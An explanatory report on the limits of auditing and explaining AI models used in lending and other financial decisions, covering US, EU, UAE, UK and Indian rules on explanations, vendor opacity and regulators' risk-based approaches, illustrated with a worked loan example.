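# The limits of auditing and explaining AI models used in financial decisions

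## How AI models take part in financial decisions, and what can be inspected

Banks, insurers and lenders use statistical models to help decide who gets credit, what customers pay and which payments look like fraud. For decades most of these models were simple formulas that an employee could check by hand. Many firms now also use machine learning, which derives rules from past cases, and large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and generate text one word or word fragment at a time. Firms often buy these models from vendors who keep the details secret. This makes it harder to explain a refusal to a customer, and harder for anyone independent to check that the model works and treats people lawfully. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against existing standards.

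### One loan application

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a four-year loan of $15,000. The figures here are invented, but the steps are typical. The bank takes her income and job history from the application form and her borrowing record from a credit bureau, a company that collects such records. She has held her job for three years, debt payments take 35% of her income, she has used 82% of her credit card limit, and she has paid late twice in the past two years. A model turns these facts into a score, and the bank compares the score with a threshold. If the bank refuses her, US law requires it to send an adverse action notice, which states the specific reasons.

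A person may review a model's score before the applicant receives a decision letter. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a post on the law firm's data blog, describes a mortgage application in which an algorithm produces a score and a recommendation, and a human underwriter reviews the file and agrees or disagrees. The reasons for denial given in the letter are a low credit score, high debt relative to income and too little collateral. Explaining only the model in such a case would leave out the underwriter's part in the decision.

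The bank sets the threshold based on what it gains or loses on a loan. If it earns $1,000 when a borrower repays and loses $9,000 when a borrower defaults, it breaks even at a 10% chance of default, because 0.9 × $1,000 equals 0.1 × $9,000. So it refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10%. A customer who thinks the refusal is unfair may be objecting to that cut-off, which no inspection of the model would reveal.

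The oldest way to get the score is a points-based scorecard:

| Factor | Her position | Her points | Most available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | Two | 10 | 60 |
| Share of card limit used | 82% | 15 | 55 |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 35% | 35 | 50 |
| Time in current job | Three years | 30 | 40 |
| Total | | 90 | 205 |

The pass mark is 110. At that score nine borrowers repay for each one who defaults, which is the 10% risk the bank will accept. Every 20 points on this scorecard doubles the odds of repayment, so at 90 points the odds are 4.5 to 1 and the chance of default is 1 in 5.5, or 18%. The reasons for the letter come from the table. She lost 50 points on late payments and 40 on card use, far more than on anything else. With one late payment instead of two, she would have scored 35 on the first line, reached 115 and got the loan. Anyone with the table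 can check all of this by hand.

Boosted trees, a common type of machine-learning model, instead combine the results of hundreds of decision trees. A decision tree is a short chain of yes/no tests (has the applicant paid late? is card use above 70%?) with a number at the end of each path. Training software builds the trees in sequence and fits each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. To score the applicant, the program starts from an average value, adds the number at the end of her path in every tree, and converts the total into a probability. These models typically use the natural logarithm of the odds as their scale, on which a starting value of −2.2 means a 10% chance of default. If 300 trees together add 0.7, the total is −1.5, or an 18% chance.

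The bank now has the same estimate as before, but without the column of points. In one tree, a late payment might add 0.05 for someone close to her card limit and 0.01 for someone far below it. In the next tree, the effect might depend on time in the job. Because the model has no single number for late payments, the bank needs another method to produce one, such as Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input factors. If each of the 300 trees has eight end points, the model contains 2,400 numbers. An analyst can print them all, but *Managing explanations*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), cites a theory that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes. The paper counts a single decision tree among the models a person can follow, but a sum of 300 trees is much harder to follow.

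A large language model can read an applicant's file as it stands, including the form, the bank statements, and an employer's letter about a gap in pay. Nobody has to convert these into columns of figures first, which is much of the appeal. The bank asks for a recommendation and a summary, and the model generates both as text. That text comes from calculations with billions of weights, the numbers a model learns in training, rather than from a table of points or a list of trees. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. A bank can also give a language model a smaller task, such as extracting the income figure from the statements and passing it to a scorecard. The scoring can then still be checked, but the applicant could be refused a loan because the model misreads the income figure.

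### Two meanings of "probabilistic"

People call both boosted trees and language models "probabilistic", and they mean different things by it.

A credit model outputs an estimated probability. The 18% means that of 1,000 people with her score, about 180 should default. Her repaying or defaulting cannot show whether the estimate was right, so checking it takes a large number of loans. The calculation itself usually involves no chance, however, so if the bank runs the same data through the same version of the model tomorrow, it will get 18% again.

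A language model can give different answers to the same input because, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues explain, it uses a random draw to choose the next word from among the most likely candidates. Suppose that at the crucial point the word "refuse" has a probability of 70% and "approve" 30%. Ten runs on the same file would then give about three approvals. Operators can remove most of this variation by setting the software to take the most likely word every time. Under either setting, the 70% measures how likely "refuse" is to come next in the text, and a bank would be making a mistake if it treated that figure as an estimate of default risk.

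Debevoise contrasts language models with non-AI algorithms, which follow a fixed path, so a reviewer can, "with enough time", trace how each input yielded an output. Boosted trees fall between the two. They are as repeatable as a scorecard, which makes them easier to test. But a reviewer could trace all 300 paths and still be unable to say in a sentence why the bank refused the loan.

### What an examiner can ask to see

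An examiner may be the bank's own validator (an employee or contractor who independently checks that a model is sound and fit for its use), an outside auditor, or a supervisor from a regulator. All three can examine much the same material. Verma and colleagues mention source code, training data, models, technical documentation and system logs.

| Material | In the loan example | If the bank bought the model |
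|---|---|---|
| Source code | The programs that train and run the model | Usually missing |
| Weights | The points, the numbers in the trees, or a language model's billions of parameters | Usually missing, though some developers publish them |
| Training data | Past loans and how they turned out; for a language model, vast amounts of text | Usually missing, often even where the weights are public |
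| Inputs and outputs | The applicant's file, the 18%, the recommendation | Available for the bank's own cases, if it keeps them |
| Records of development and use | Design documents, test results, logs of when staff overrode the model | The vendor's summary of development, plus the bank's own logs |

The first two rows might fit on one sheet of paper for a scorecard, but they are separate for a trained model. The code may be a general-purpose program that thousands of firms share, while the numbers that led to this particular refusal are in the weights.

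A bank has outside access to a model if it can only send inputs and see outputs, and inside access if it can also examine the weights and internal computations. Buyers mostly have outside access. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that vendors may be reluctant, for proprietary reasons, to explain how a model works or how they trained it, which hinders independent validation in places that require it. Firms have little choice but to use language models built by others, since they generally lack the money and computing power to build their own. Published weights help somewhat, because a bank can run the model on its own machines and examine its internal computations. Even then, according to the same paper, it remains hard to assess how the model will behave in future.

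Building a model in-house doesn't guarantee good records either. According to Verma and colleagues, developers in the industry often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as time-consuming and optional. One result is poor oversight of errors in the data, especially in datasets from outside vendors. Even an examiner with full access rights may find that nobody recorded the information she needs.

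### What counts as an explanation

Official bodies define explainability differently, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collect several of their definitions. US regulatory agencies define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs". The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, defines it as the degree to which someone can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, says people affected by an outcome should get easy-to-understand information about how the system arrived at it. A technical manual might meet the US definition but not the other two.

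The paper draws its own distinction between explainability and interpretability, which suits financial decisions well. Explainability is the extent to which a person can be told why a model produced a given output. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow the model's inner workings directly. The scorecard has both. Boosted trees have little interpretability, and any explainability they have comes from post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces afterwards. Both properties are matters of degree, so a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may have to accept the answer "yes, to a certain extent".

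Others define these terms differently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that NIST, the US standards body, nearly reverses them, using explainability for how a system made a decision and interpretability for why. Debevoise uses interpretability for how understandable and helpful an output is to its intended user. By that definition, a clear refusal letter is interpretable even if nobody can understand the model behind it. A contract that promises a bank an "interpretable" model could therefore mean very little.

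Debevoise also divides explainability into five kinds, which the loan example illustrates. The bank can explain the steps it took and who took them (process), what the model is for and how it works in outline (design), what information went into it (data), the main factors behind the refusal (rationale), or the exact mechanism that produced the output (model). Debevoise argues that US credit law requires the rationale but not the mechanism, and that human loan officers could not explain the mechanism of their own judgements either. Whether a stated rationale is true is a separate and important question.

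Different people also need different explanations. The applicant wants to understand her own case so that she can correct a mistake or do better next time. The most useful explanation for her may be a counterfactual one, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision, such as the one about having a single late payment. The validator has to check the model's behaviour over thousands of applicants, including whether the estimated risk rises with each late payment, as it should, and what happens to people with almost no borrowing history. A supervisor needs this overall picture too, but uses it to judge the bank, including whether the bank has noticed any unlawful pattern in its refusals and can answer for it. The supervisor could learn almost nothing about that from a letter to one applicant, even a good one.

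### How much firms buy, and how well they know it

The most useful current figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth in a series of surveys the Bank conducts with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full questionnaire. About 86% of the firms use AI, compared with 75% in 2024, though the regulators warn that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit comparisons between years.

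Vendors supply a growing share of the AI systems that UK financial firms use. Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that third-party systems make up 39% of all AI systems in the survey, up from 33% in 2024 and 17% in 2022. Among the systems that firms rate as highly material, the share is 53%, up from 35%. Highly material systems are only about 7% of the total, and not all of them are credit models, so the figure is an indirect guide to lending.

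Firms know third-party AI systems much less well than their own. Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of third-party AI, against 77% for systems they had developed internally, and 81% said they relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead. In the 2024 survey, according to Tech Monitor, 46% of firms had only a partial understanding of the AI they used and 34% claimed a complete understanding. The two surveys don't show a trend, because the newer figures separate bought systems from those built in-house, which also makes them more informative.

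Few firms let AI make the final decision. DIGIT reports that 80% of firms that completed the full survey have deployed AI agents (systems that can carry out tasks with some independence), mostly to support human decisions. Only 2% have agents with broad autonomy, and no more than 9% expect to use agents within a year for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Language models that approve or refuse loans by themselves are therefore still rare in Britain, and a more realistic example is a model that prepares the file for an underwriter.

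The worldwide evidence is weaker. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026. Participation was voluntary, and more than a third of the firms had fewer than about 50 employees. Of all the firms surveyed, 54% were at least piloting AI in credit risk modelling, and 63% had built internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI sell. The same project surveyed 130 regulators, and 79% of them rated explainability as critical or important to their objectives, but only 37% of firms counted opacity among their operational risks. The report's summary puts the share of firms that have adopted explainable AI methods at 50%, but a chart of the technologies in use shows 79 of the 352 firms, or 22%. The lower figure seems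 safer to rely on.

People disagree about what a customer, a bank or a regulator should insist on in these conditions. Some hold that a firm should not make a decision about a person if nobody can explain it. Others would require more explanation when the stakes are higher, so they would ask for more from a model that helps to refuse mortgages than from one that sorts emails. Still others hold that testing a model's results matters more than explaining how it reached them.

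## The view that a decision nobody can explain should not be made

Many consumer advocates hold that a bank should not refuse someone a loan if nobody can explain why, however accurate its model is on average. Some computer scientists and at least one central bank hold similar views. Better Markets, a US nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made this argument in November 2026 when criticising the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank that can't explain a model's refusal can "claim its processes are credible".

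Better Markets (2026) and the National Consumer Law Center (2026), which speaks for low-income clients, had already written to Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee about explainability that August. Their concern does not amount to opposing AI in finance. In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, Better Markets agreed that failing to adopt AI can create risk, for instance in monitoring fraud.

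### What reasons are for

The woman in the loan example scored 90 points when she needed 110. Suppose one of her two late payments belongs to a stranger with a similar name. If her letter gives late payments as a reason, she can check her credit bureau file, find the mistake and dispute it. Her corrected score is 115, and she gets the loan. If the letter told her only that she had scored 90, she would not know where to look.

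Reasons also help an applicant whose file is accurate. She lost 40 points on card use and needs 20 more to pass, so paying down the card might be enough. A wrong reason could harm her. If the bank blamed her short time in her job, she might wait years before reapplying, even though full marks for time in the job would only bring her score to 100, which is still too low.

Other applicants want an explanation so they can dispute the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main US law against discrimination in lending, forbids lenders from rejecting applicants because their income comes from public assistance. An applicant who never learns that her benefits counted against her doesn't know she has grounds for a complaint.

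The bank also needs reasons, because the same law bars discrimination by race, sex, religion and several other traits. A model can discriminate by race without being given anyone's race, since a mix of harmless-looking facts, such as a zip code and a type of shop, can stand in for it. A bank can measure how often it approves different groups, but if it finds a gap, it has to know which factors produce it before it can tell whether they are legitimate measures of risk. Holders of this view conclude that a bank that can't explain its refusals can't know that it obeys the law.

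Reading a model can also expose mistakes that good test results hide. The best-known case is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), which describes models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. The models learned from hospital records that asthma lowers the risk. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Researchers caught the error because they could see the rule. Something similar could happen in lending. If a bank prevents defaults in one group of borrowers by watching them closely, a new model might learn that the group is safe, and the bank might then stop watching.

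### The US duty to give specific reasons

US law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974. The Senate committee behind the change argued, as advocates still do, that lenders who know they must explain their decisions will discriminate less, and that applicants who are given reasons can correct mistakes and learn where their credit is weak.

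Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. Saying that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender must name the factors it used, even when an applicant wouldn't see what they have to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is the age of a car.

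This duty requires the lender to name a factor but not to say how or why it counted, so it is narrower than people often assume. The woman's letter could list late payments and high card use without mentioning the single late payment that made the difference.

A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, helps applicants correct errors. If the bank relied on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant she can get a free copy of the report and dispute what is in it. FinRegLab (2026), a research organisation that studies financial technology, confirms that both laws apply to machine-learning models and that notices must "specifically and accurately" explain the principal reasons for a denial or a higher rate.

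Some uses of AI fall outside these laws. If a model flags a customer's payments as possible money laundering and the bank files a report with the authorities, US law forbids the bank from telling her about the report. A rule that every AI decision must be explained to the person affected couldn't apply there.

### The circulars of 2022 and 2023

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the ECOA, stated that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use a machine-learning model too complicated for anyone to identify those reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defence. Post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender must be able to check that they are accurate, which the bureau warned may not be possible with less interpretable models.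 According to an article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary, using a third-party model doesn't excuse lenders either.

Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal, which lenders can tick. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not rely on this list if the reasons on it didn't match the real ones. If a model marks an applicant down for her profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate explanation. If a lender cuts a customer's card limit because of what she buys, "purchasing history" is probably too vague.

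Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a bulletin from the law firm WBK, reports that the withdrawals included "multiple guidance items" on adverse action notices for AI and complex credit models, which fits both circulars.

The withdrawal changed less than it might seem. The circulars interpreted the ECOA and Regulation B, which still require specific reasons, with no exception for complicated models. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, warned that state regulators, courts and private plaintiffs may have adopted positions from the withdrawn documents. A lender now has more room to argue about how specific a reason must be, and perhaps less cause to fear the bureau, but it would still struggle to defend giving no reason at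 all.

For the same reason, Better Markets' call for a guaranteed explanation adds fairly little to what Regulation B already requires, although a new rule could restore the clarity lost with the circulars. The proposed independent audits would change more. Supervisors already expect banks to validate their models independently, as FinRegLab notes, but a bank's own employees can do that work.

### The European right to an explanation

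EU law imposes a similar duty through data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's consent. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

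For years it was unclear whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in its recitals, the introductory passages that guide interpretation but aren't legally binding. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017) that people had a right only to general information about a system.

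Credit bureaus had another way to avoid explaining decisions. SCHUFA, a German bureau, sold scores to lenders and maintained that the lenders made the decisions. The lenders didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the scores, so the firm that owed an applicant an explanation could be unable to give one. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. The bureau, which knows how it calculated the score, then has the duty to explain it. This probably doesn't apply to a vendor whose software a bank runs on the bank's own computers, since the bank produces the score itself.

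The CJEU settled the larger question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. A mobile phone company had refused the contract to a customer known as CK after Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments, automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. The explanation she received appears to have been false. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic. Dun & Bradstreet had told her a score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in 2019. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although it had disclosed nothing further. CK sued again.

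The Vienna court that heard the new case noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, although the refusal had rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. An expert appointed by the court thought she needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the explanation herself.

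The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. If there really were two different results, the company would also have to explain the difference.

But the judges did not endorse the expert's list. They held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and few people could use an equation to do that. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such a counterfactual explanation would be more useful to the loan applicant than the list of factors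 she would get in the United States.

Under the ruling, a company cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by citing trade secrets. If it believes the information contains a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled this out because the interests must be weighed case by case.

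This largely answers vendors who fear that explanation duties would force them to give away their products. It is weaker as a check on whether explanations are true. CK had reason to be suspicious because the refusal didn't fit the good score. But most applicants will get an explanation that sounds plausible, and an authority or court will examine the formula only if somebody starts a dispute.

### The AI Act and its new dates

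The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Most firms keep a person involved, and the rules may not apply when an underwriter actually weighs the case herself. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers more of these cases. It classes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless it is used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical documentation, and design the system so that a lender can interpret its output and a person can oversee it. Lenders must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and put competent people in charge of it.

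Article 86 of the Act gives people whom such a decision significantly harms a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for firms, says that the right also covers decisions that involve a human, and that the firm using the system owes the explanation. The developer only has to supply the information the firm needs to write one. A bank whose vendor doesn't cooperate could therefore owe an explanation it cannot give.

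The European Union has postponed the high-risk duties for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It did so through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing firms, gives the same new date for stand-alone high-risk systems. Systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly, so a lender that installs a scoring model before that date and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the new duties for years.

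The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in another chapter, so according to the timetable's wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. Applicants would be unwise to rely on this right until someone with authority settles the point.

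| EU rule | Credit decisions it covers | Who must act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR rights | Solely automated decisions, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | The firm that makes the decision or produces the score | 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even with a human involved | The lender | 2 August 2026 on the wording, arguably 2 December 2027 |
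| AI Act, high-risk duties | AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness | Developer and lender | 2 December 2027, with a grace period for existing systems |

### A ban on methods the bank doesn't understand

The American and European rules mostly concern what the applicant learns. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates has gone further by also regulating what the bank must understand. Its *Model Management Standards* cover all models, including AI, that licensed banks in the country use in decisions. One mandatory requirement is that if a bank doesn't fully understand a methodology it acquired from a third party, "then it must not be considered fit for purpose."

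Under the surrounding articles, a bank always owns its models and answers for every modelling choice, even one made by a consultant. When a vendor provides support, the bank must transfer the vendor's knowledge to its own employees within a set time. It can't use outside consultants to justify a lack of technical staff, and if its staff can't manage a complex model, the bank should simplify or replace the model. A bank may use a ready-made model that a vendor has fitted to outside data only if it can't collect enough data of its own, or for a short time while it does so.

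The rule refers to a "methodology" rather than a model, but a vendor would probably struggle to argue from this wording that a bank need only understand how boosted trees work in general, without seeing the 300 trees in the product it bought. The CBUAE also requires banks to "fully understand the contributions" of third parties, and it counts ready-made calibrations, the fitted numbers in a model, among those contributions.

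A strict reading would exclude large language models, because nobody fully understands how they arrive at their answers, including the companies that build them. Few of the UK firms in the Bank of England's survey fully understand the third-party AI they use, so many of them would struggle to comply with such a rule. The UAE central bank's own later guidance on AI is more flexible. According to The National's *UAE Central Bank issues new guidelines on the use of AI* (2026), the guidance calls for a governance framework that suits each firm's size and complexity, and holds boards and senior managers accountable for AI systems.

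### Rudin's case for models people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known technical argument for this view. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues against the usual compromise, in which a firm keeps a black box (a model that is too complicated to follow or that its owner keeps secret) and adds a post-hoc explanation.

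She argues that such an explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it were, it would be the same as the model, and the firm wouldn't need the original. Suppose a simple set of rules agrees with a bank's complicated model on 90% of decisions, and the bank uses those rules to write its letters. If the rate holds among 10,000 refusals, 1,000 people will receive reasons taken from rules that would have approved them. The other 9,000 may also get wrong reasons, because two models can reach the same answer from different factors.

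Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It can draw on more than a hundred facts about a person, and the company keeps the formula secret. A clerk's typing error can therefore raise someone's score without anyone noticing, much like the stranger's late payment in the loan example. Rudin and her colleagues found that a model with three short rules, based on age, sex and the number of past offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. She argues that people still buy black boxes partly because a company can sell a secret formula more easily than three rules that anyone could copy. The harm from a wrong score also doesn't fall on the company.

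Rudin's proposal is more moderate than her paper's title suggests. She proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, anyone who introduces a black box would have to report how accurate the interpretable options are. Whether the first rule would stop lenders from using black boxes depends on how much accuracy they would lose with interpretable models, which is an empirical question.

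Rudin's argument is also strongest for data in columns, such as income, card use and late payments. A three-rule model cannot read an employer's letter about a gap in pay. A bank that accepts her reasoning could still use a language model to extract figures from documents and a scorecard to make the decision.

### The objection that people can't explain themselves either

Psychology gives some support to Debevoise's point that human loan officers couldn't explain the mechanism of their own judgements. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered. A loan officer who rejects an applicant because of her accent might likewise sincerely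 believe that the reason was her income. If banks could use only decision-makers who fully understand themselves, they couldn't use human underwriters.

The objection does defeat the version of the view that demands the complete mechanism behind every decision. US law requires only the principal reasons, even when a person makes the decision. Under the commentary to Regulation B, that person's reasons must relate to facts in the file that she actually reviewed, so an underwriter who refuses a loan because of a bad feeling can't give that as the reason in the letter.

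Long before machine learning, lenders wrote underwriting rules and adopted scorecards, partly because loan officers were inconsistent and sometimes prejudiced. So the fair comparison for a new model is often the scorecard it replaces. A bank that moves from a scorecard to a model nobody can read gives up the ability to check decisions by hand.

A model's decisions are easier to test than an underwriter's. A bank can rerun the model with one late payment instead of two and see whether the decision changes, whereas an underwriter who says what she would have done may be mistaken. But a fault in a model also affects more applicants. A prejudiced loan officer harms the applicants she handles, and another bank may well approve them. If both banks buy the same model, both can make the same mistake about an applicant, and nobody at either bank will be able to explain why.

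## The view that the explanation required should depend on the stakes

Many financial regulators would let a bank use a model that nobody can fully explain, as long as little depends on it or other safeguards limit the damage it could do. They treat explainability as a matter of degree and ask for more of it when a mistake would do more harm. A model that sorts emails may need no explanation, while one that helps to refuse mortgages needs a good one. If the bank can't explain a model as well as required, it can partly make up for this with safeguards called compensating controls, such as closer monitoring or a limit on what the model may decide.

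Holders of this view also count the harm of giving up a model that is hard to explain. Suppose criminals attempt 1,000 fraudulent payments a month at one bank. A model nobody can follow stops 900, and a simpler one stops 800. If the bank has to use the simpler model, another 100 frauds succeed every month. When the first model blocks a genuine payment, the customer can usually sort it out with a phone call, so she needs an explanation less than someone refused a mortgage.

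The Financial Stability Board (FSB) took this position in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which lists 12 practices for financial firms. One is to "adopt more explainable AI or consider compensating controls" where appropriate and feasible. The FSB describes the list as a menu, so firms don't have to follow it.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues make the fullest argument for this view in a September 2025 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The proposals are their own and are not binding.

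### Why the hardest models to explain face the strictest demands

Supervisors in several countries already expect banks to grade their models by risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Under these guidelines, a firm typically has to consider how much depends on a model, how complex it is, how uncertain its inputs are and how it could affect customers. The higher the risk grade, the more often and thoroughly the firm must check the model.

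The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) counts a lack of explainability as part of a model's complexity. So if a bank uses boosted trees for mortgages, the model gets a high grade partly because it is hard to explain. Because of that grade, the bank faces closer questions about the model's logic and assumptions, the ones it is least able to answer. A bank using a scorecard for the same job would face fewer questions and could answer all of them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call this ironic.

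It makes sense to check a model more when nobody understands it, but some of the checks may be impossible. A validator could spend twice as long on the 2,400 numbers in the boosted trees and still be unable to say why the model refused someone. The bank must then drop the model, accept a weak explanation, or get permission to fall short of the standard. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to make such permission an official option.

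### Waivers for models that perform better

Their first step is more cautious. Following the European Banking Authority, they suggest that banks should avoid unnecessary complexity. A developer who wants to use a complex model would have to compare it with simpler ones in various scenarios and show how much better it performs. This is close to the weaker of Rudin's two proposals.

If the complex model is "unambiguously and significantly better", a supervisor could let the bank use it even though it doesn't fully meet the explainability standard. Suppose the bank makes 10,000 loans a year on the terms in the loan example, and 500 borrowers default with the best simple model but only 450 with the complex one. On each of the 50 defaults avoided, the bank earns $1,000 instead of losing $9,000, so it gains $500,000 a year.

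Pérez-Cruz and colleagues attach conditions. The explainability gap must be limited, and the supervisor must consider how risky the use is. The bank would frequently test whether the model's outputs stay consistent as circumstances vary, and outsiders might run some of these tests. It would also monitor the outputs continuously, and might need better control of its data and more human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers could stop the model in extreme or unexpected situations. Where a failure could seriously hurt customers or the bank itself, the bank would have to be ready to stop using the model as soon as it found a flaw. A lender would therefore probably have to keep its old scorecard working as a fallback.

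These waivers would apply to supervisors' guidelines on model risk and wouldn't release a US lender from its duty to give a refused applicant specific reasons. They would also do little for large language models, because a bank would struggle to describe the gap in its knowledge of them as limited. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that firms using these models don't know how the developers trained them, which may limit the models to low-risk activities.

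### Stricter treatment of capital models

Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Some large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. A bank has an incentive to arrive at a low figure because capital is expensive, but depositors or taxpayers may have to pay if the figure is too low.

Supervisors have worried about opaque capital models since at least 2001, when the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, wrote that a "black box" that a bank's own staff don't understand well gives no confidence in its estimates. Some banks have adopted machine learning in their capital models anyway, including Intesa Sanpaolo in Italy, which has used it to calculate capital for credit risk. Dutch regulators have pointed out that the capital rules require results to be "plausible and intuitive", but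 that an AI model sometimes produces a counterintuitive estimate that is more accurate than the traditional one.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest a compromise in which supervisors could allow complex AI models only for certain types of risk and lending, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement. Under Basel III, the current international standard, a bank's risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk) can't fall below 72.5% of the figure the standard formula gives.

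Suppose the standard formula gives a bank risk-weighted assets of $100 billion. At a capital requirement of 8%, the bank needs $8 billion. Its own model gives $60 billion, which would reduce the requirement to $4.8 billion, but the 72.5% floor keeps it at $5.8 billion. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for AI models (an invented figure), the bank would need $6.8 billion.

This control works even if nobody understands the model, because it limits the damage whatever the cause of the error. It also weakens the incentive to build the model. In the example, the bank's saving over the standard formula falls from $2.2 billion to $1.2 billion.

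### India's guidance on models that banks buy

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), has put much of this approach into guidance. It released a draft on 24 June 2026 and took comments for a month (RBI press release, 2026). The guidance now appears to be final. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* reports that the RBI issued it on 3 December 2026 and that it replaces a 2002 chapter on credit risk models.

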